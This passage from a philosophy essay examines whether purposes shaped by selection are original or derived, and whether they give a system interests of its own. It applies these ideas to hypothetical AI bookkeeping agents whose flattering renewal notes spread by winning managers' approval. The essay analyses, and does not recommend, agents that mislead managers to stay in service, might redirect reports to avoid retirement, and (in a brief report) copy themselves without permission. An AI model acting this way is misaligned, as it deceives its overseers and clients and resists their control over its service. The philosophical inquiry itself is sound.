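### Searle's contrast

Dennett gives examples of intentionality, or aboutness, in the Philosophy Now interview *Minds and Machines*. A map of Dublin is about Dublin's streets, *War and Peace* is partly about Napoleon in Russia, and a person's thoughts are about whatever he is considering. Many people think that only the thoughts have intentionality in a basic way. The map's intentionality is derived, because it is about Dublin only through people drawing it and reading it that way.

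The philosopher John Searle applied this contrast to computers in 1980. He imagined following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols so well that his written answers looked like a native speaker's, although he understood no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so its symbols mean something only to the people who program and use it. As *Intentionality* (Allen, 2001) summarizes his view, human mental states are intrinsically intentional because they involve understanding, while a computer's states are intentional only metaphorically. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he held that running a program is not enough for thought.

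Searle later took a similar view of functions. According to Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Searle held that hearts have no functions apart from those we read into them, because "the only norms are in us". On this view, aeroplane wings are really for flying, because engineers designed them for that, but eagles' wings are not. Dennett objects that a biologist who thinks eagles' wings are for flying would then be no closer to the truth than one who thinks they are for displaying feathers. Anyone who accepts the selected-effects account has to reject Searle's view of functions, but could still accept his view of thought.

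Dennett argued in 1969, as Allen notes, that the intentionality of computers is derived. He later kept that claim and extended it to humans.

### The vending machine in Panama

Suppose a drinks machine made in the United States contains a device that accepts quarters and rejects other coins. When it accepts a coin, it enters an internal state that we might read as "this is a quarter". A metal slug of the right size and weight can put it into the same state. The device obeys the laws of physics in both cases, so accepting the slug is a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters.

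Dennett then imagines the machine being shipped to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, so standard vending machines can't distinguish them. In Panama the quarter-balboa is the right coin, and a US quarter is no better than a slug. The machine works exactly as before, but different coins now count as mistakes. Dennett adds a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years of service in America. Inspecting the machine and its counter wouldn't settle whether it is right about the next quarter-balboa or still mistaking balboas for quarters.

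Dennett agrees with Millikan that the answer depends on selection. If the new owners chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but local people may gradually come to rely on it without deciding what it is for. Dennett compares this to Darwin's unconscious selection. The people in Panama want the right coins, so they are more like the pointer-keeper than managers swayed by a renewal note.

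Searle could agree with everything so far, because he thinks a vending machine has no purposes of its own. Dennett then turns to frogs, which flick their tongues at small, dark, moving things, usually flies. He imagines zookeepers taking a few endangered frogs to a place without flies and shooting food pellets past them. The frogs eat the pellets, and those best at seeing pellets leave the most young. After enough generations, the frogs' eyes are for detecting pellets, although there was no exact moment when this became true.

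In Dennett's final example, adapted from Hilary Putnam, you are carried off in your sleep to a planet whose "horses" look like ours but belong to another species. When you wake, you see one and say "a horse". Dennett thinks your memories of horses establish that this is an error only if your idea of a horse was already restricted to one species. Many people have never needed to distinguish a species from its lookalikes, so there may be no fact about whether they meant only the species or the lookalikes as well.

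In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, a reply to critics, Dennett (1993) explains that he deliberately chose a very simple device. Everyone agrees that what counts as an error by the device depends on what its users want, so anyone who thinks people are different has to say which feature of a person determines what counts as an error in some other way.

The three cases make it plausible that what counts as an error depends on circumstances outside the thing that makes it, but they do not establish that it always depends on somebody else's purposes. The vending machine's errors depend on what its owners want, but a frog that lives on pellets would have eyes for detecting pellets even if the pellets were seeds that happened to fall from a tree, rather than food from zookeepers.

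### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's other thought experiment concerns purposes more directly. Suppose you want to be alive in the year 2401, and the only way is to spend four centuries in cold storage. Your capsule will need protection and power. A fixed building could provide both, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through the site. You therefore build a giant robot to carry the capsule, which can move away from danger and look for energy.

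Other people have had the same idea, so the robot will meet rivals. Some may be worth cooperating with, while others may try to live off it. You can't foresee what will happen, so you design the robot to work out new goals for itself as circumstances change. After a few centuries, it may be busy with projects that have little to do with you. Another robot may have persuaded it to give up its mission, and then its actions could endanger you.

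All the robot's goals descend from those you gave it. If an artifact can have only derived purposes, you are the source of every purpose the robot has, including those that work against you. Dennett calls this view "client centrism" and argues that anyone who accepts it for the robot must accept it for people. Human bodies evolved as survival machines for genes, so the genes would be the source of every human purpose, even the purpose behind a decision to have no children. Dennett thinks that if you reject that conclusion about yourself, you should accept that a sophisticated enough robot can have real purposes.

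The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested to Dennett that an artifact might acquire original intentionality over time but could not have it when it was first made. Dennett replied that there is no threshold to cross, just as no animal was the first member of its species. He also thought that a system's past matters less than its ability to respond flexibly to whatever happens next, although its recent behaviour is good evidence of that ability. This emphasis on present abilities departs from the selected-effects account.

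### The argument and its premises

*The Myth of Original Intentionality*, a 1990 essay by Dennett that Nanay quotes at length, argues for the same conclusion without the robot. Elsewhere Dennett compares a shopping list in someone's head with one on paper. Neither has meaning in itself, he thinks, because what the items mean depends on "the role they play in the larger scheme of purposes". His reasoning has two premises about where purposes come from, and one about whether they are real:

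1. An artifact has the purposes it has because of its role in the plans of its makers or users.
2. Humans have the purposes they have because of what natural selection designed them for, which is the same kind of dependence.
3. Human purposes are therefore derived too.
4. Human purposes are nevertheless real.
5. Being derived therefore does not make a purpose unreal.

Dennett's conclusion rules out only one reason for denying that a machine has real purposes, namely that somebody designed it. Whether any particular machine has them remains open. Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between natural selection and a designer.

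### Whether natural selection has anything to lend

The most obvious reply to Dennett is that a purpose can be derived only from something that has purposes itself. The rental company's agents can get the purpose of keeping accurate accounts from the company, because the company wants accurate accounts. But natural selection has no purposes, so humans cannot have derived theirs from it in the same way.

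Dennett thought philosophers had not taken his premise seriously enough. In *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett 1994), he points out that no biologist disputes that human bodies come from a process that tracks the "interests" of genes. But he puts "interests" in quotation marks, and a critic can accept all the biology without agreeing that genes have interests in the ordinary sense.

Dennett (1990) gives a fuller answer in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, using the example of a bird that lays four eggs. If birds that laid three or five left fewer surviving young, there is a good reason for laying four, although no bird or designer ever thought of it. Selection "recognizes" the reason only in the sense that birds with the better design leave more descendants. The process looks intelligent to us because the designs that failed have disappeared.

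Dennett also argues that selection and human designers differ only in degree. Some engineers have brilliant insights into why a design will work, while others adopt whatever solution occurs to them and might easily have missed it. Although evolution has no foresight, engineers have only imperfect foresight.

To make the two seem closer still, Dennett imagines bioengineers who have secretly bred plants and animals for millions of years. If they hid their work well, biologists might be unable to tell which organisms the engineers had designed. All the biologists he asked agreed that artificial selection leaves no sure marks. Martians who received a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah might notice that the hen neglected her eggs and the Pekingese could not look after itself. But they might also mistake the swallow for a pet because it likes to nest in buildings.

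This shows that we can't always discover a design's origin by studying the design, but not that the origins are alike. Two renewal notes can be identical even if the company installed only one of them. The comparison with a dull engineer doesn't remove the difference that matters here, because even an engineer with no foresight wants the bridge to stay up, while nothing wanted birds to lay four eggs.

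Dennett's premise is hard to dispute if it means only that explaining human purposes requires mentioning something outside humans. Basl and Sandler call this explanatory derivativeness. But then his conclusion is weaker than it sounds. It means only that human purposes have a source outside humans, which doesn't require anyone to have held those purposes first.

Dennett's descriptions of genes raise a related problem. He calls them the "Unmeant Meaners" because human purposes come from them and theirs come from nobody. In the 1995 book, he also describes them as the original source of human intentionality. Yet in the 1990 essay that Nanay quotes, he sees no need or room for original intentionality anywhere. If every chain of derivation ends with genes or with the process that selected them, original purposes seem to exist, though not where Searle put them.

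### Whether selection explains what an individual is like

Nanay challenges the same premise on biological grounds. Human purposes can derive from natural selection only if selection helps to explain them, and philosophers dispute whether it explains any individual's traits.

Sober thinks selection can explain why a trait is common in a population, but not why a given animal has it. Suppose an animal is born with a useful mutation and has a daughter who inherits it, while the animal's brother, who lacks the mutation, dies young. The daughter has the trait because the mutation occurred in her mother, who passed it on. Her uncle's death played no part. On Sober's view, selection only removes individuals, so mutation and inheritance explain the traits each one has.

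Neander replies that Sober's argument overlooks cumulative selection, in which one change builds on another. When selection spreads a simple eye to more animals, there are more chances for a mutation to improve it. Without the earlier selection, the improved eye would probably never have arisen, so selection helps explain why an animal today has such an eye. She accepts that his argument holds when selection only spreads a trait without changing it.

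The renewal notes spread in that simpler way, with the line in memory becoming more common but its wording staying the same. Sober and Neander could therefore agree that selection explains why nearly every agent writes notes, but not why one particular agent does. That agent writes them because its parent's memory contained the line. If agents had kept rewording the line and the most effective versions had spread, Neander could say that selection also helps explain why this agent's notes are so persuasive.

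The dispute weakens Dennett's argument less than it first seems to because, as Nanay points out, Dennett can make the argument about the human population rather than about individuals. The claim that selection only eliminates is a greater threat, but human minds are as clearly a product of cumulative selection as anything in biology. Nanay himself has defended the view that cumulative selection can explain an individual's traits when resources are limited. He objects that Dennett's argument depends on one side of an unsettled dispute being right.

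### Whether selection can do what a designer does

Nanay's other objection would apply even if Neander were right. One thing can partly explain another without being the source it derives from. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it, but nobody would say its colour derives from his care with the coffee. A computer's purposes are derived in a stronger sense, because the programmer's design is enough to give the computer its function, just as designing a corkscrew to open wine bottles is enough to make that its function.

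Natural selection does not act on the thing whose function we want to explain. It favoured the hearts of your ancestors because they pumped blood. To conclude that your own heart has the function of pumping blood, we have to add that it is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to decide what belongs to a type, and thinks Dennett can use none of them:

- **By function:** Hearts are the organs whose function is to pump blood. But function is what we were trying to explain, so this is circular.
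- **By form:** Hearts have a certain shape and structure. But a fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and a badly malformed heart is still a heart.
- **By descent:** Hearts are copies, through genes, of earlier hearts. But an eagle's wing descends in the same way from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, and a wing is not a foreleg.

Counting only recent ancestors would separate the wing from the foreleg, but it would also separate the eagle's eye from the amphibian's eye, which are just as far apart in time and seem to be the same type of trait. For Nanay, the difference is that selection came to favour forelimbs for a new effect but kept favouring eyes for the old one. How far back we may go would then depend on the trait's function, which makes the explanation circular again.

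This objection also threatens every version of the selected-effects account that relies on copying, because each bases a conclusion about a present item on the success of earlier ones. If Nanay is right, step 2 of the argument about AI agents fails as well.

A defender of the account can answer that we can ask about something's function before deciding whether it is a wing. We can start with a line of copies and ask which effect explains why its latest members exist. The eagle's forelimb belongs to a line whose early members helped animals to walk and whose later members helped them to fly. Godfrey-Smith's modern-history version counts only recent selection, and "recent" can refer to a stretch of time or a number of generations, so the limit is vague but not circular.

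The contrast with artifacts is also less sharp than Nanay suggests. Suppose a factory turns out thousands of corkscrews, and one has a straight spike instead of a spiral. Although nobody designed that object, it has the function of opening bottles because it is a bad copy of something that was designed. Nanay sees no difficulty in reasoning from the type to the individual item when goods are mass-produced. If we can classify the straight spike as a corkscrew because of what it was copied from, we should be able to classify a malformed heart or a garbled line in an agent's memory in the same way.

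A designer's intention is not always sufficient either. Dennett imagines an inventor who tries to make a new kind of alarm clock but makes only a paperweight. Users can also override a successful design, as when the owner of an obsolete mainframe computer uses it as a boat anchor. Dennett concludes that an inventor is just another user, though one who usually knows more about the device than others do.

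Nanay's objection therefore counts against Dennett's claim that selection and designers create functions in the same way, but it does not show that selection can't create them. Nanay also says that his argument does not prove that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

### Content that does not come from other content

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accept that evolution produced human minds, but deny that this makes human thoughts derived. In their view, content is derived if it depends on content that already existed. A red light means "stop" because people who could already think about stopping gave it that meaning. Evolution produced brains that can think, but it has no thoughts itself, so the content of human thoughts is non-derived, even though it has causes.

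In a 2005 reply to *The Myth of Original Intentionality*, they also complain that Dennett conflates several claims, including the claim that humans have only derived intentionality and the claim that there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality. If the distinction made no sense, it would make no sense to say that human intentionality is only derived.

Adams and Aizawa can also reject the choice Dennett offers in the robot case. Their definition doesn't require a thing to be alive or to lack a designer, so they can say that the robot started with goals its designer gave it, but that four centuries of dealing with the world might give some of its later states content that doesn't depend on anyone else's. Human thoughts would have original content too, for a similar reason.

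The main weakness of their position is that they have no agreed theory of how non-derived content arises. They also concede that derived and non-derived content differ only in how they come about. A map and a thought can both be about Dublin, so it is less obvious why the source of the content should matter so much.

Adams and Aizawa write about what thoughts mean, not about the functions of traits, and their definition gives an odd result if we extend it to the renewal note. The note wins renewals by changing what managers believe about an agent, so it could not have this function unless the managers already had thoughts. On a strict reading, the function is therefore derived, even though no manager gave the note its purpose. But the false eyes on a moth's wings also work by misleading other minds, and nobody thinks that birds give the moth its purposes. A better definition would count a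 purpose as derived only if it was somebody else's first. By that test, neither the false eyes nor the note has a derived function.

### Three possible outcomes for the contrast

The dispute could end in three ways. Philosophers might abandon the contrast between original and derived purposes, as Dennett wanted. They might redraw it so that original purposes begin wherever undirected selection does. Or they might keep it because of something other than selection, such as conscious understanding. Each outcome would lead them to a different conclusion about the renewal note and the purposes it is usually compared with.

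| Outcome | A person's plan to visit Dublin | An agent's accurate accounts | A note that nobody chose for its effect | A note that the company tested and installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast dissolves | Derived | Derived | Derived | Derived |
| It moves to undirected selection | Derived from something original | Derived | Original | Derived |
| It rests on conscious understanding | Original | Derived | Original only if the agent understands what it is for | Original only if the agent understands what it is for |

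If the contrast depends on conscious understanding, the history of the notes doesn't matter. An agent that understood nothing would have no purposes of its own, however its notes had spread, while one that did understand might make winning renewals its own purpose even if the company had installed the note, much as a child can want to be a musician because of her parents' plans. Other philosophers base the contrast on whether a system maintains itself, which also would not depend on who selected its traits.

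The argument from selection needs the line between original and derived purposes to be drawn in a different place, and Millikan's view of function offers the best support for this. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), Millikan asks where she and Dennett disagree, given that both base their theories of mind on natural selection. Dennett thinks that we identify what selection designed something for by interpreting it, much as we interpret people's behaviour by assuming they are rational. Several interpretations may then fit equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. For Millikan, design comes before interpretation. We can expect a smoke alarm to sound when there is smoke because somebody designed it to, and we can expect an animal to go on acting sensibly because selection made it that way, whereas sensible behaviour that had arisen by accident would probably not last.

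She accepts that what selection favoured a trait for can be vague, but thinks the vagueness is local and limited. Losing the evidence of a history does not make the history indefinite. If the rental company had deleted its records, people might never find out why the notes spread, but there would still be a fact about whether they spread by winning renewals. Purposes that selection creates would then exist whether or not anybody attributes them, which makes selection a plausible source of original purposes.

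This outcome is a problem because it would make the renewal note's function closer to an original purpose than most of what people want. The note has a direct function, as does the resemblance of barnyard grass to rice. Planning to visit Dublin did not help anyone's ancestors leave more children, so on Millikan's account such a plan gets its function from mechanisms for planning, which selection favoured for other effects. If "original" means only that a purpose began with undirected selection, the term no longer singles out minds, for which philosophers had reserved original purposes. The argument could then show that the note's function is original, but this would be a poor reason to count the AI system as an agent in the full sense.

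If human purposes are derived too, critics lose an objection to AI agents. Jaeger's point that an algorithm's goals always come from a programmer or another living agent would no longer set algorithms apart, since human goals also come from something else. But the argument from selection would lose its main support too. It infers that the note's function is the agent's own (step 4) from the fact that no designer supplied it (step 3). If it doesn't matter whether a purpose has an outside source, the lack of a designer doesn't matter either. The purpose of keeping accurate accounts, which the company gave the agents, would be just as much their own.

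Dennett would look instead at what the agent can do. He grants real purposes to the imagined robot because it protects itself, controls its own behaviour and revises its goals. Plants never do this to the same degree, and we can explain all their behaviour by treating them as survival machines. Suppose the managers stop reading the notes. An agent that goes on writing them is like a plant, because the line in its memory explains everything it does. An agent that noticed the change and tried other ways to stay in service, such as sending its reports to somebody else, would be more like the robot. We would have reason to say it was trying to stay in service, whether or not the company had written the line itself.

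## From having a function to having a norm or good of one's own

A renewal note that nobody reads fails to do what made earlier notes spread. Step 4 of the argument is the stronger claim that the standard the note fails to meet belongs to the agent, so that the failure is also bad for the agent. Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of interests, or a good of one's own. A thing has interests in this sense if events can be good or bad for it, whether or not it feels anything.

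### A stick, some crystals and three replies

Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, questioned whether causal history is enough to give a thing a purpose, and Moosavi retells two of his examples. In the first, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays, but nobody would say the stick is there in order to create a backwash. The second example is clay crystals, which are not alive but replicate and can therefore undergo natural selection.

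The stick, like the single leaking hose, has no rivals, so it is a problem for Wright's formula but not for the selected-effects account. The crystals are a harder case. Suppose rough crystals break apart more easily than smooth ones, and each fragment starts a new crystal. Rough crystals then become more common, and by Millikan's definition their roughness has the function of breaking them apart. If a rough crystal stays whole, has anything gone wrong for it?

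One reply is to accept that crystals have functions. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, argues that goals and functions exist throughout inanimate nature and come in degrees. On the theory Babcock defends, goal-directed things tend to return to their path after a disturbance and to find it from many starting points. A bacterium swimming towards food does both, guided by the changing concentration of chemicals in the water. A ball circling in a bowl does too, guided by gravity and the bowl's curve, but it has much less freedom to stray. Babcock also agrees with Bourrat that beach rocks can have functions. Waves sort the rocks by density, so hardness might have a function low on the beach and lightness higher up.

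If Babcock is right, the crystals are no longer a counterexample, but step 4 becomes harder to defend. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl would have a goal, but it is no better off for getting there, so having a goal does not show that reaching it is good for the thing that has it. Babcock also locates the source of a thing's goals outside it, in the chemical gradient or in gravity, so this account gives us no reason to call those goals its own.

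Another reply is to require cumulative selection, of the kind that produced the eye. This would exclude simple crystals that only become more common, but it would also exclude the renewal note, whose wording stayed the same as it spread. It is also unclear why accumulated improvements should give something a good of its own. After a million years of improvements, the crystals might be very good at breaking apart, but we would still have to ask why breaking apart was good for them.

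Bedau himself requires a benefit. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, he contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which has a goal, with a pendulum returning to rest, which does not. He thinks the difference involves value. The philosopher Peter McLaughlin similarly holds that we can say the heart is for pumping blood only if we regard the result, such as survival, as good for someone or something. According to Moosavi, even Wright now accepts a view of this kind. On such views, the crystals' roughness has no function, because spreading does the crystals no good.

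Only the last reply deals directly with the question that step 4 raises. But on that reply, we must know who benefits before we can say that a trait has a function, so we cannot use a history of selection to determine whether the agent benefits.

### Basl's route from selection to interests

Basl tries to derive interests from selection without assuming a benefit at the start. Moosavi quotes two definitions from his 2019 book, which apply to organisms that feel nothing:

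- **Good:** Something is good for an organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one.
- **End:** An organism has something as an end if and only if there was selection for it, at the level of individual organisms, in the population from which the organism descends.

Basl thinks interests of this kind meet three requirements. They are not arbitrary, because a real history determines what they are. They do not reduce to what people or other organisms want. And satisfying them is good for the organism itself, because the ends are its own.

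The definition includes the phrase "at the level of individual organisms" so that the ends belong to the whole organism and not just to its parts. Selection favoured oaks whose roots absorbed water well, so absorbing water is one of the oak's ends. If we extend the definition to AI agents, the renewal note meets the condition, because managers keep or drop whole agents. The lonely persona's line of memory does not, because it spread while making its agents less likely to stay in service.

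On this view, winning renewals is one of the agent's ends, and anything that helps it win them is good for it. So a gullible manager is good for the agent, and an audit that exposes the notes is bad for it.

These conclusions may matter less than they seem to. *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (Basl 2014) distinguishes psychological interests, which require attitudes such as liking or wanting, from "teleo interests", which require only that a thing is organized towards ends. Basl argues that if plants have teleo interests, then so do machines, but that people can ignore those of machines.

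First, people usually want a machine to do what its makers built it for, so its interests rarely conflict with theirs. Second, when there is a conflict, people's legitimate psychological interests take priority. For example, someone who does not want children may have an operation that stops their reproductive organs from working. Basl also thinks biologists would be allowed to grow a million trees and then destroy them if they could learn something important about the origins of plant life and there were no other bad effects.

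The first reason does not apply to the renewal note, because nobody built the agents to win renewals by flattery, and a flattering agent's supposed interest conflicts with the client's whenever it displaces a better bookkeeper. The second reason still applies. If Basl is right, a manager who deletes the line about closing notes frustrates one of the agent's ends but does not wrong the agent.

Moosavi reports that by 2019 Basl held that teleo interests generally have no moral significance. Basl supported this by imagining the last woman on Earth, who is deciding whether to destroy her remaining machines before she dies. Most people would say that she has no obligation to spare them. Moosavi points out that this would also be true if machines had no interests, and thinks Basl needs to explain why genuine interests should never count.

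### What a causal history leaves out

Moosavi accepts that organisms have ends and that reaching an end usually benefits someone, but denies that a history of selection can establish either step in Basl's reasoning.

The first step infers that a trait has an end from the fact that it was selected. But natural selection involves no choice, only differences in how well organisms survive and reproduce. An effect can explain why a trait is still there without being the trait's end, as the backwash explains the position of the stick. Basl could define "end" so that the right history is always enough, but then we would need another reason to think that reaching such an end was good for anything. If a thing exists because earlier things performed some task, that does not make the task worth performing unless we assume that it is good for the thing to go on existing.

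The renewal note shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the agents could feel and suffered throughout every job. Their notes would still have the same history and function, but each successful note would prolong its agent's suffering. Basl could answer that such an agent has two conflicting interests, a teleo interest in staying in service and a psychological interest in being shut down. But the only evidence for the teleo interest would be the notes' history, and the question was whether that history shows that anything is good for the agent.

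Basl's second step infers interests from ends. Moosavi objects that the thing with the end may not be the thing that benefits. An exercise routine, for example, can have the purpose of making someone fitter without benefiting from it. Even when pumping blood helps keep the heart alive, it is a further question whether this benefits the heart.

### Who benefits from a renewal?

The agent is the obvious candidate for having a good of its own, since it stays in service, but it is hard to say what it would lose by being retired. Suppose a manager retires one of a hundred agents with identical memories, and the other ninety-nine carry on. If an agent's good consists in its memory remaining in use, nothing bad has happened. If it consists in that particular agent continuing to run, the retirement is a loss, even though all the agent's traits survive in the others. The history of the notes is the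 same in both cases, so we can't use it to decide which view is right.

The line of text that produces the notes is another candidate. In the fleet where managers renew 90% of note-writers, 97% of agents have the line after twelve rounds, but any particular note-writer has only about a 28% chance (0.9^12) of lasting that long. If "doing better" means lasting and spreading, the text does much better out of the notes than a typical agent does. But a line of text, like a clay crystal, doesn't seem able to benefit from having copies.

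It is also possible that nobody benefits. The rental company earns money from renewals, but if managers fill every vacancy with another of its agents, it collects the same rent whichever agents stay. The clients may be worse off, since the notes keep some poor bookkeepers in service.

Moosavi argues by elimination that nonsentient organisms have interests. Any function requires a beneficiary, and some functions of a tree's parts do not depend on the interests of anything outside the tree, so the beneficiary of those functions must be the tree. One might apply the same reasoning to the note and conclude that if neither the company nor the clients benefit from it, perhaps the agent must.

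This argument works only if the note has a function in Moosavi's sense, which already requires a beneficiary. Someone who doubts that agents can benefit from anything will conclude that the note has no such function. The argument is more persuasive for trees because many people already think that water is good for a tree. Moosavi acknowledges this limit and presents the argument as a way to clarify our existing commitments, not as a test of which things have interests.

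### Norms from present self-maintenance

The organizational account looks for norms in what a system does now. On the version that Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno published in 2009, as Moosavi explains it, a self-maintaining system can give its parts functions only if it meets two conditions:

- **Closure:** The system's overall structure and the processes inside it depend on each other, so that the system could not go on existing without its own activity.
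- **Differentiation:** The system produces distinct parts that each contribute to the whole in a different way.

If an animal's heart stops, the animal dies, so the animal's own way of existing seems to determine what counts as failure, without reference to a designer or ancestor. The two conditions are meant to exclude simpler things that also help keep themselves going, such as a candle flame. Babcock reports that Mossio and Leonardo Bich similarly distinguish closure from mere cycles, such as the water cycle, which depend mainly on outside conditions.

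Defenders of this approach complain that historical functions make no difference to what a system does now. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, describe this as the charge that such functions are "epiphenomenal". Suppose two fleets have identical files. In one, the notes spread because they helped agents win renewals. In the other, a new version of the model made every agent start writing them yesterday. The two fleets will behave identically from now on, but the notes have a selected function only in the first. A standard that makes no difference to what an agent does is a poor candidate for a norm that the agent follows.

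Selected-effects theorists can reply that a function is part of the explanation of why a trait is there, and was never meant to be an extra cause in the present. That explanation does differ between the two fleets. A trait's history also makes it easier to say what the trait is failing to do when it malfunctions, as when a note goes to an unread log. García-Valdecasas and Deacon reject the account but count its treatment of malfunction as an advantage.

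This is a good defence of history as a source of functions in Garson's thin sense, but it does not support step 4. We can explain why a note is there, and know when it has failed, without any reason to say that the agent has failed.

The organizational account would give us such a reason if the bookkeeping agent were a self-maintaining system. The agent is part of a loop in which its note gets it renewed, the renewal keeps it running, and it then writes another note. Its other habits contribute in different ways, such as by preventing mistakes, and each renewal preserves them all. But its parts do not build or repair one another. The memory file stays the same until someone changes or deletes it, and other people provide the servers and electricity. The rental company seems a better candidate, since its agents bring in the rent that pays for the servers they run on. Any function the notes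 had on this account might then depend on what they did for the company.

Garson argues that the account also finds functions where there are none, as in panic disorder. One panic attack makes a person watch anxiously for bodily sensations, which makes another attack more likely. The person may also avoid the place where the attack happened and so never learn that it is safe. Each reaction helps maintain the disorder in a different way, but doctors regard the disorder as a dysfunction. Organizational theorists might answer that the relevant system is the person, whom the disorder does not help to maintain. They would then have to explain why the person's persistence, rather than the disorder's, sets the standard.

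Moosavi's criticism therefore also applies to the organizational account, because if it is wrong to infer a benefit from a causal history, it is also wrong to infer one from a causal loop. The stick, too, contributes to its own persistence by creating the backwash that holds it in place. Closure and differentiation describe a much more complicated arrangement of causes, but they do not show that it is good for the arrangement to continue.

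### Whether selection comes too late

García-Valdecasas and Deacon make four objections of their own to selected-effects theories. Two apply only to "bare" versions, which count any effect of an inherited trait as a function. On a bare version, the heart's red colour could have a function, because animals inherit the colour along with the pumping. Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it already deals with this problem.

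Their third objection, which applies to every version, is that natural selection does no physical work. It only filters traits, and organisms must already have done the work of surviving and producing surplus offspring before there is anything to filter. Similarly, the managers' decisions remove some agents and leave others, but they do not produce any persuasive sentences. A selected-effects theorist can agree. Millikan's definition refers to what earlier items did, which required work, but she does not have to provide a physical theory of how they did it.

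The fourth objection is that the account leads to an infinite regress, because today's hearts get their function from earlier hearts, which got theirs from still earlier ones. But the account requires only that the earlier items had the right effect. The first renewal note led to a renewal without having any function, so the series can begin with it.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon also argue that benefit comes before selection, because selection preserves a trait that was already doing some good. This point is more damaging to step 4 than their other objections. The first renewal note helped to keep one agent in service before notes had any history. Whether that was good for the agent was already settled in the first month, and the later success of other notes could not change it.

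Their alternative defines function by the work an organism does, moment by moment, to avoid breaking down. A mammal, for example, must produce heat to replace what its body loses. In principle, we can measure this work at any instant, as we can a ball's speed, without knowing the mammal's ancestry or predicting its future. The renewal note probably has no function under this definition. It may persuade a manager to keep paying for a server, but the agent itself does no work to stop its files from decaying.

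### Acquired preferences and inherent values

Heylighen (2026) applies similar ideas directly to AI in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Like Barandiaran and colleagues on the bacterium, Heylighen traces values to the fact that living things die unless they keep producing their own components (autopoiesis).

AI systems do not produce their own components. Heylighen argues that if a data centre lost power, the AI would stop and do nothing to restore the power. Its goals come from the people who give it tasks. It can learn from human writing and feedback to prefer some answers to others, but Heylighen calls these "acquired preferences" and denies that AI has "inherent values".

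Heylighen's other argument is that people select AI systems for being useful to them, whereas natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce. But not every trait of an AI system is selected for usefulness. The renewal notes spread because they impressed managers, whether or not the agents that wrote them were useful. Heylighen recognizes that pleasing users can be harmful, and says that AI tends to become sycophantic. However, selecting agents that impress the people who decide on renewals also selects agents that stay in service, so the contrast with organisms is less sharp than Heylighen suggests.

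The claim that an AI system would do nothing to keep itself running is also open to doubt. Müller and colleagues mention systems that have copied themselves onto other computers without permission. Heylighen could reply that such a system copies itself only as a means to some task that a person gave it. One could test this by checking whether the system still tries to keep itself running when doing so would not help with the task. The history of the renewal notes cannot settle the question, because it would be the same whether or not the agents would do anything else to stay in service.

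Heylighen's main argument does not depend on either of these claims. Even if selection favoured staying in service, the agents would not be producing and repairing themselves as organisms do. But Moosavi's question arises again. An organism's activities may tend to keep it alive, and it may have an evolved drive to stay alive, but calling whatever serves that drive "good" assumes that survival benefits the organism. Many people find this plausible for a tree, but they are then relying on a judgment about what benefits trees as well as a description of how trees maintain themselves.

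### Which accounts let step 4 through

None of these writers discusses renewal notes, so the verdicts below are inferred from their views.

| Account | Does the note have a function? | If the note fails, is that a failure for the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Garson's thin sense of function | Yes, if the agents compete for a shared resource | Not on this basis alone |
| Babcock | Yes, to some degree | Not on this basis alone |
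| Basl | Yes | Yes |
| Bedau and Moosavi | Only if renewal benefits someone or something | Only if the agent is what benefits |
| Organizational account | Only if it helps to maintain a self-maintaining system | Only if the agent is that system |
| García-Valdecasas and Deacon | Probably not | No |
| Heylighen | Not discussed | No, because the agent has no inherent values |

Only Basl's account allows step 4 without further evidence about the agent. But Basl also counts design as selection, so the result is the same whether or not the agent had a designer. A kitchen knife could also have an interest of this kind, so having one is a weak reason to call something an agent in the full sense.

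Having an interest is also different from acting by a norm. Barandiaran and colleagues count something as an agent only if it regulates its behavior by norms it generates itself. A bookkeeping agent that writes the same note every month does not adjust its behavior according to whether its notes succeed, even if their success is good for it.

Selection might still help produce this kind of regulation. Heylighen borrows the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", a mechanism inside an organism that stands in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Something similar could evolve in the fleet. Suppose a chance edit gives one agent an instruction to check whether the manager opened its last note, and to try a different approach if she did not. If agents with this instruction keep their places more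 often, managers will copy it without knowing it is there.

Those agents would correct their own behaviour by a standard that nobody had chosen for them, which is closer to what Barandiaran and colleagues have in mind. Selection would explain how the agents acquired this ability, but they would regulate themselves because of what they could do now, and an identical instruction written by a programmer would work just as well. We would still need a reason to think that staying in service was good for the agents, since a thermostat also corrects itself without being any better off when the room is warm.
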